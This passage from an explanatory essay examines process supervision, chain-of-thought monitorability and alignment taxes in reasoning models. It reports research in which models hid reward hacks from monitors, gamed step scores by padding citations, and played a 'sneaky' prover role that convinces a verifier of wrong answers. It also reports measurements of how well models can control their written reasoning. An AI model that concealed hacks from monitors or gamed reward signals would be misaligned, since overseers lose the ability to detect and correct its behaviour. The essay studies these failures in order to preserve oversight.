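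Someone who tracked hacking by its vocabulary would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half, although features of the solutions suggested that it had increased. A monitor that needed only one mention to flag a hack would have done better. The share of hacks with at least one mention fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, so the monitor could still have caught most of them at the end. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned hacks became only about 10% less common.

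This was one small run, and the excerpt gives no margins of error. The features associated with hacking are a proxy for it, and some may also occur in honest solutions. The result is still valuable because the penalty came from an error in ordinary training, whereas Baker's team applied theirs deliberately.

### Small exposures in released models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both found that, while training models they later released, they accidentally let the scoring systems see the models' reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization with which OpenAI shared a draft of its findings, examines the OpenAI case in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the most affected reasoning model, graders that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of the attempts. At Anthropic, the error exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes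 for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI concluded that its error had probably done little harm. Seeing the reasoning did not measurably change the graders' scores, and the models scored about the same on a monitorability test throughout the affected training. In most of its separate experiments, OpenAI had applied such pressure to more samples than in any released model, again without damaging the properties it measured.

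Redwood Research mostly agreed, saying that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining concern is that training might remove the rare statements an overseer would most want to read. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, and the grader penalized only those attempts. That would be about 15 attempts in a million, too few to change the average score or the result of a general test of monitorability. (The review gives ten times this figure, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%. OpenAI staff thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

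An auditor of a factory's records has the same problem. Testing whether the gauge measures ordinary parts correctly reveals little about whether someone changed the entries for the few worst ones.

### Training that scores only the output

Rewarding a model's answer also changes its reasoning, even when the grader never sees that reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Researchers call this effect spillover. Redwood Research writes that researchers have observed spillover, and considers it plausible that it affects monitorability more than the small accidental exposures did.

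Evidence is mixed on whether training makes written reasoning more or less faithful. Reinforcement learning on hard problems favors the use of written reasoning, which may be why o4-mini's steps were so often necessary. According to Young, the Anthropic team found that training on outcomes raised faithfulness a little at first and then stopped helping. When that training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

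*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studies models that take both images and text, and finds that continued training for accuracy often lowered faithfulness. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training on material from the same domain as the test raised accuracy but not necessarily faithfulness. These results suggest that rewarding answers encourages faithful reasoning only to the extent that such reasoning helps the model get the answers right.

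Developers also often reward short reasoning to save computing costs. This mild pressure doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning, but it can still remove information a monitor needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly while still answering correctly. A judging model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the average rating fell modestly, from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200.

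Written reasoning could also stop showing the real process if models can control how they write it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 reasoning models on instructions such as writing the reasoning entirely in lowercase. The frontier models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Longer reasoning made them less likely to comply, and one small model's compliance rate fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI took this as a sign that models would also struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor.

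Eight months later, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier finding, which concerned particular models and a particular training run. But developers can no longer assume that more reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to manipulate. Cheng also points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has unusually strong control over its reasoning, which nobody knew when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

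### What the laboratories say

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several laboratories and universities called readable reasoning a useful but possibly fragile opportunity for safety. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability, which is a softer request than asking for a ban on training against the reasoning.

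OpenAI goes further in its March 2026 post, which describes an ongoing commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. OpenAI built an automated system to detect breaches of this policy, found that it had broken the policy by accident, and kept it in place. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) cites Google's small run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

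Anthropic's record is more mixed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists the technical error that affected three models, an earlier one in the training of Opus 4.6, and a misunderstanding about Opus 4. The later technical error went unnoticed for a long time. According to the post, Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning for the claims in its risk report, so protecting it was not a top priority. That is a fair defense of the risk report, but it doesn't make the reasoning trustworthy evidence for anyone else who wants to use it.

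These policies are hard to reconcile with step-level supervision. Training a model on scores for each line of its chain of thought puts direct pressure on the reasoning, even if the purpose is good. But leaving the reasoning unscored sacrifices some capability.

### Rewarding correct steps and penalizing revealing ones

The experiments by OpenAI and Google penalized text that revealed something unwanted, whereas step-level supervision in mathematics rewards correct text. A model that omits a necessary step from a proof leaves a gap that a competent verifier marks down, but it can avoid the penalty for mentioning a hack by omitting that sentence, and the solution is still complete. The evidence of concealment therefore applies directly to such penalties, but only by analogy to rewards for valid steps.

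A developer who means to reward correct reasoning steps can also penalize a model for revealing a hack. Suppose a model working on a program writes that the tests check only one value, so it will return that value. A step judge would rightly mark this as a bad step, but an attempt that took the same shortcut without writing that sentence would score better.

Penalizing wrong turns raises a similar problem. A model that tries an idea, notices that it fails and backs up has written some false lines. If each false line lowers its reward, the model can improve its score by making fewer mistakes or by writing fewer of them down, and a reader of the text could not tell which it had done. Lightman's "neutral" label for valid but unhelpful steps does not solve this, because an abandoned attempt often contains plain errors.

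Some evidence comes closer to ordinary step supervision. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding by Chua and Evans that reward models judging the whole chain of thought preferred unfaithful responses to faithful ones, for every model and cue they tested. Presumably, a tidy argument that leaves out the cue looks better than one that mentions relying on it. The researchers who trained models on images and text also tried giving credit only when the answer was right and the reasoning supported it. When the training data included misleading examples, the model learned shortcuts instead of how to tell valid reasoning from invalid. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, adding a reward for faithfulness to one for correct answers seemed to make the two cancel out, so the model learned little.

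None of this measures how rewarding valid steps in mathematics affects faithfulness. Uesato and colleagues counted faulty steps, and the later studies of process reward models mostly counted right answers. A fall in faulty steps is an improvement if the developer wants a sound proof, but it doesn't show whether the text has become a better or worse guide to what the model is doing.

DeepSeek's verifier graded finished proofs, and one way around the difficulty is for a developer to do the same while leaving the earlier scratch work unscored. Training could then change the scratch work only indirectly, though it may still do so. Another way is to use step scores only to choose among finished attempts, as Lightman and colleagues did. The scores then don't affect the model's weights unless the developer later trains it on the chosen attempts.

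### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar and colleagues propose a reward on the reasoning that takes no view of whether its content is good or bad. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward for chain $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right],$$

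where $\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)$ is the probability of that output given the prompt $x$ and chain $k$, and $|o_i|$ is the output's length. Suppose there are four chains. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.275 and the reward is positive. If the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero. Vague reasoning that could precede anything earns nothing, while a chain that announces a hack before the model carries it out earns as much as an equally informative honest one.

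A model could also earn this reward by giving its words private meanings, so the researchers penalize changes to the outputs that follow a given chain. On the science questions, their method recovered 56% of the monitorability lost to 200 steps of training for brevity, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

They also tried to repair a small model that had trained under pressure from a monitor and whose reasoning concealed most of its hacks:

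| Model | Hacks that the monitor caught | Honest attempts that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired, without the penalty on changed meanings | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired, with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The monitor caught only 3.9% of hacks by a control model that was rewarded for longer reasoning and wrote about the same amount, so the gain came from what the text contained. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the fully repaired model's hacks. By the formula for imperfect inspection, discarding the flagged attempts would reduce the odds that an accepted attempt was a hack by only about a third.

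## Do step-level methods carry an alignment tax?

Leaving a model's reasoning alone keeps it informative but gives up a way to improve it, while supervising it takes labor and computing time. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) measures an alignment tax by comparing a team that has to use the safer method with one that may do whatever produces the most powerful system. The tax is the second team's advantage. Both teams need the same budget, or the comparison will leave out the expense of labels and checks.

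| Part of the tax | What a developer could measure |
|---|---|
| Labels and checking | Hours of labeling, and the computing time to run the checker |
| Lost capability | The difference in success on the same tasks for the same budget |
| Longer or more constrained reasoning | Extra text and waiting time per answer |
| Slower adoption | How many developers use the method, and how soon |

Labels are mostly a fixed cost. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels to get the roughly 800,000 they trained on. Assuming 30 seconds per label and $50 an hour, that labeling would take about 9,000 hours and cost about $450,000, or less than half a cent per answer if the checker is used on 100 million answers. The computing cost of running the checker recurs with every answer.

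### The "negative alignment tax"

In 2023 OpenAI announced that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain". The claim rests on Lightman's experiment, in which two reward models picked from the same pool of finished solutions, so generating the solutions took the same compute for both. The comparison left out the cost of the labels.

The results on recent exams show where the advantage came from:

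| Exam | Questions | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |

On the three AP exams, which American students take for college credit, the outcome reward model did worse than a simple vote, so part of the process model's lead over it reflects the outcome model's poor performance. In physics, the process model beat the vote by two questions. On the AMC mathematics competitions, where the outcome model was useful, the process model beat it by four points. The chemistry and physics exams extend the result slightly beyond mathematics, but only to other questions with an answer key.

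OpenAI's announcement describes process supervision as directly training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. In this experiment, though, the researchers never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the step scores. They used the scorer only to choose among a fixed model's attempts, so the results don't show how well it would work on a model that adapts to it. Later experiments did train small models on step scores, and the successful ones gained one to five points over training on the answer key. Several of those gains depended on an added answer check, a format rule, or stopping before training collapsed. A slightly negative tax on accuracy is therefore plausible in training too, if developers can limit how much the model games the step scores.

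The claim about safety has less evidence. Lightman and colleagues argued that rewarding reasoning that humans endorse is inherently safer than rewarding outcomes, but they measured only how often the chosen answers were right. An alignment tax is the performance lost in making a model safer, so measuring it requires measuring safety too. Their experiment found a better way of choosing answers, which might also be safer.

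### Why DeepSeek left step scores out

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 and then dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
- A learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole training process.

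DeepSeek's researchers agreed that step scores were good for ranking finished answers and for guiding a search. But in large-scale reinforcement learning, they judged the benefit too small to justify the added computing time. They gave no figures for this comparison and cautioned that their failure did not prove the method unworkable.

DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers instead of scoring steps. R1-Zero, the version trained this way without first imitating worked solutions, solved 77.9% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model built on the same base. Step scores were not necessary for a large improvement on problems with known answers, although they might have added to it. DeepSeek also reported that its most reliable graders, which were fixed rules and a model that compared answers with a key, did not extend well to open-ended writing.

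Some of the three reasons have held up better than others. Judging steps has become easier, since by 2026 researchers could train good error-finders using only verdicts on whole solutions. Defining a step is still awkward outside mathematics, particularly when an agent fails because of something it didn't do.

The concern that models would game the scoring has held up, but retraining the scorer does not always stop the gaming. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a small model had to cite a minimal set of features sufficient for a conclusion, and a program scored its process without error. The reward gave more weight to including the right features than to leaving out unnecessary ones. Within 25 training steps, the model was padding its citations. The average surplus rose from 0.5 features to 2.0, and the share of exactly minimal sets fell from 58% to 33%, while the reward went up slightly.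 The scorer had no errors for retraining to fix, so the researchers had to change the weights in the reward.

Developers have since kept to exact checks where they can. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trained its Mellum 2 models only on tasks with a programmatic test of correctness. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this avoids a separate reward model whose noise could dominate training. That argument applies to any learned scorer, whether it scores steps or answers. DeepSeek went back to a learned verifier in late 2025, but this was for proofs, where it had no answer key and Shao and colleagues wanted to get past the limits of final-answer rewards. The verifier graded whole proofs, so DeepSeek still didn't have to divide the reasoning into steps.

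### What does checkable reasoning cost?

A developer can also make a model's solutions easier for others to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured the resulting loss in accuracy on grade-school mathematics. They first trained a model only to get answers right. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions became largely unintelligible. Human judges with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling whether it was correct.

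The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover earns a reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it. Each round retrains the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones, and then trains the prover against the new verifier. The only labels come from the answer key, so the game tests how much making solutions checkable reduces performance, not the effect of step labels.

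By the end of training, human judges could assess the helpful solutions as well as they could before any reinforcement learning, and the prover had become much more accurate. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the tax at about 20 percentage points (60% accuracy instead of 80%).

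An alignment tax can lower a model's accuracy without reducing the number of answers someone can use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the more accurate of two models solves 80 of 100 problems and the more legible one solves 60. If a hurried reader can confirm 65% of the first model's correct solutions and 90% of the second's, the reader ends up with 52 confirmed answers from the first and 54 from the second. The tax matters most when nobody intends to check the answers.

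Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss in accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained to do both jobs was right 22.3% of the time. That gap may exaggerate the benefit of using two models, because the single model had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee also did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

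When the jobs are separated, the rewritten solution can be correct without being faithful to how the solver found the answer, which makes it less useful to an overseer checking whether the solver took shortcuts. The developer also has to run a second model for every answer, so part of the alignment tax shifts from lost accuracy to extra computing time.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures a similar trade-off for overseers who read the reasoning. OpenAI trained a family of models that spanned a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, and had each reason for different lengths of time. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used more compute per answer. With that same compute, the larger model could have reasoned for longer and would have been slightly more capable but harder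 to monitor. Choosing the small model therefore sacrifices some capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once and measured capability only in mathematics, science and programming, so the size of the tax elsewhere is uncertain.

An option that requires less compute is to ask the model follow-up questions, such as whether it used a hint, and read the reasoning behind its reply. This made OpenAI's models easier to monitor, especially when their initial reasoning was short. The overseer needs to do this only when an answer looks suspicious.

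Developers who have trained a model to reason briefly face the same trade in reverse. The reward for informative reasoning that Anwar and colleagues propose restores some of what such a model has lost, at some cost in length. They applied it on science questions from one collection and tested the model on three others:

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Savings in length given up |
|---|---|---|
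| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 56.3% | 19.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 42.4% | 17.8% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 27.5% |

The developer recovers much more than it gives up on the first two tests, but slightly less on AIME. Retraining preserved or improved accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME, so the main drawback was longer reasoning, which a developer would need to measure separately for each kind of work.

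### The training signal that a developer gives up

Not scoring the reasoning has a drawback too. In the experiment by Baker's team at OpenAI, penalizing a model for writing about cheating helped until the model learned to conceal the cheating. Because concealment is hard to detect, *CoT Monitoring* concludes that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training hard against the reasoning. The tax here is a lost opportunity to improve the model, but OpenAI later used the term for extra computing time and slightly lower capability.

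*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI as aiming to accept this tax by avoiding strong direct pressure on the reasoning. This lets OpenAI use the reasoning to detect reward hacking in its frontier models and internal agents. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much capability it gives up. The early gain in Baker's experiment suggests that it gives up some, but that gain came from one set of programming tasks.

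Two findings make the downside of leaving the reasoning unscored look smaller. In OpenAI's 2025 study, rewarding outcomes did not noticeably reduce monitorability over two large training runs. One test in that study had appeared to show a late decline, but Guan and colleagues later traced this to random variation in cases where the behavior had almost disappeared.

They also argue that a model multiplying two long numbers can leave out 2 × 2 = 4 without becoming harder to monitor, because any competent reader will fill in that step. A developer who wants to detect misconduct therefore needs less text than one who wants a full record of the computation.

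### How much can an overseer foresee?

Byrnes thought the tax on process-only supervision might be zero or negative for 2023's AI systems, but expected it to become enormous for systems powerful enough to transform society. He discusses a form of MONA in which the only training signal comes from audits of some of the steps the system proposes. Such a system learns to propose whatever will look best in an audit, whether or not it helps the project.

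Byrnes's first objection is that the auditor lacks context. Suppose a system designing an airplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. Someone who has not followed the design can't tell whether this is an excellent idea. The auditor also has to distinguish it from all the similar questions that would lead nowhere. If one proposal in 1,000 is useful, and the auditor approves that one and 1% of the others, only about one approved proposal in 11 is useful. A more thorough audit would raise that proportion, but Byrnes argues that the auditor might eventually have to redo much of the project.

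The second objection concerns steps meant to gather information. A system might propose buying a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't see whether the system is really unsure, so training rewards requests that seem informative to the auditor. Finally, an overseer will reject good steps that no human understands, as top Go players would have rejected AlphaGo's Move 37.

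These objections apply to checks that require an overseer to foresee how useful a step will be. They apply much less to checks of whether a step is valid or permitted. A program that checked only whether Go moves were legal would have accepted Move 37. Lean accepts any valid inference, however strange, so a model that writes formal proofs can discover things its overseers would never have thought of. An agent that may not read private messages loses whatever it could have learned from them, but it can still find new ways to do its work.

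This suggests a way to lose less performance, in which the system learns from outcomes which steps are useful and step checks only rule some out. But rewarding outcomes brings back the incentive to plan around the checks, which MONA removes at some loss of performance. Where nobody can check the outcome, a developer has to rely on foresight and accept whatever performance is lost.

Byrnes assumed that future AI would learn mostly by reinforcement, somewhat as a human brain does, and warned that his conclusion might not apply to language models. Language models learn a great deal by imitating human text before any overseer approves a step, so they have less to learn from the approvals. He also worried that he might have missed good answers to his objections. The size of the future tax is still a forecast, because nobody has built his two teams and compared them.

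### Is quality free?

Manufacturers had a similar dispute about whether better quality pays for itself. They used a classification from the 1950s by Armand Feigenbaum of General Electric, who divided the cost of quality into prevention, appraisal and failure. Later writers usually divide failures by whether the company finds them before or after delivery.

| Cost | In a factory | For a reasoning model |
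|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Training, better machines and designs | Training on step judgments, correcting bad data |
| Appraisal | Inspection and testing | Running a step checker or an answer check |
| Internal failure | Scrap and rework | Discarded attempts and retries |
| External failure | Returns, repairs and lost customers | Wrong answers that users act on |

In the model long associated with the engineer Joseph Juran, the cost of control rises without limit as defects approach zero, so the cheapest level of quality is below perfection. Let $d$ be the share of defective items, $L$ the cost of each defect and $a/d$ the cost of control per item. The total cost per item is

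$$T(d) = \frac{a}{d} + Ld,$$

which is lowest at $d = \sqrt{a/L}$. If a defect costs $100 and $a$ is one cent, the best defect rate is 1%, at a total of $2 per item. Reducing it to 0.1% would raise the total to $10.10.

Philip Crosby, who directed quality at the conglomerate ITT, rejected the idea of an acceptable number of defects in *Quality Is Free* (1979). He did not mean that prevention costs nothing. He meant that doing the work right the first time costs less than all the inspection, rework and complaints that it avoids. In terms of the model, he denied that the last defects are always ruinously expensive to prevent. Suppose 2% of items are defective, again at $100 each, and that preventing every defect costs $1.50 per item, with partial prevention costing proportionally less. Failures cost $2 per item with no prevention, so the cheapest defect rate is zero. If full prevention cost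 $2.50, the cheapest choice would be none at all. (Costs that rise in proportion lead to an all-or-nothing answer, as in Deming's rule.)

The industrial evidence mostly favors Crosby over the older model. Garvin's study of air conditioners found that Japanese makers' total spending on quality was less than half of what the best American plants lost to failures alone. In *Exploratory Evidence on the Behavior of Quality Costs* (1996), Christopher Ittner followed manufacturing plants over time and found that failure costs generally kept falling with little or no increase in spending on prevention and appraisal. The manufacturers that the GAO visited reported both fewer defects and fewer inspectors. Juran's later work also allowed that the optimum could be zero defects in highly automated production.

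None of this proves that every improvement pays for itself. Companies that lose money on a quality program may be less likely to keep records of it or to welcome researchers. But accounts of quality costs tend to omit damage to a company's reputation, which would make prevention look less worthwhile than it is. The main lesson from the plants is that prevention can keep saving money after the company has paid for it, which the older model leaves out because it compares costs at a single moment.

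Both cost curves are realistic for reasoning models. Once a proof is in Lean, checking its last step costs no more than checking its first, and the check leaves no invalid inferences. Hand labeling is closer to Juran's curve because the remaining errors are those on which even experts disagree. Step judgments that improve a model's weights can save money on every later answer, as Crosby expected of prevention. But the developer also has to pay to detect gaming and repair the scorer, a cost DeepSeek raised in its third objection.

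### The same checker on a long task and a short one

Suppose each step an agent takes costs $1 in computing time and has a 2% chance of being wrong. One wrong step ruins the attempt, but only a free, exact test at the end reveals the failure, and the agent then starts again. A step checker costs 10 cents per step, catches 80% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of good ones. The agent redoes each rejected step. All errors are independent.

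| Average cost of one completed task | 40 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final test only | $89.75 | $5.53 |
| Step checks and final test | $55.86 | $6.01 |

On the long task, only 45% of unchecked attempts succeed, and each failure wastes $40. With the checker, 84% succeed, and the saving of about $34 per task easily covers the checks. If the checker cost $200,000 to build, it would pay for itself after about 5,900 tasks. A developer who had to rebuild it for each new model version and ran only 5,000 tasks per version would lose money.

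On the short task, 90% of unchecked attempts already succeed, and a failure wastes only $5. Even if the checker itself is free, using it raises the cost by 9%. At these prices, the checker starts to save money when a task reaches 11 steps.

If the short task has no final test, the agent delivers its first attempt. The checker then lowers the share of wrong results from 9.6% to 2.1% for an extra 88 cents, so it is worth using if a wrong result costs the user more than about $12.
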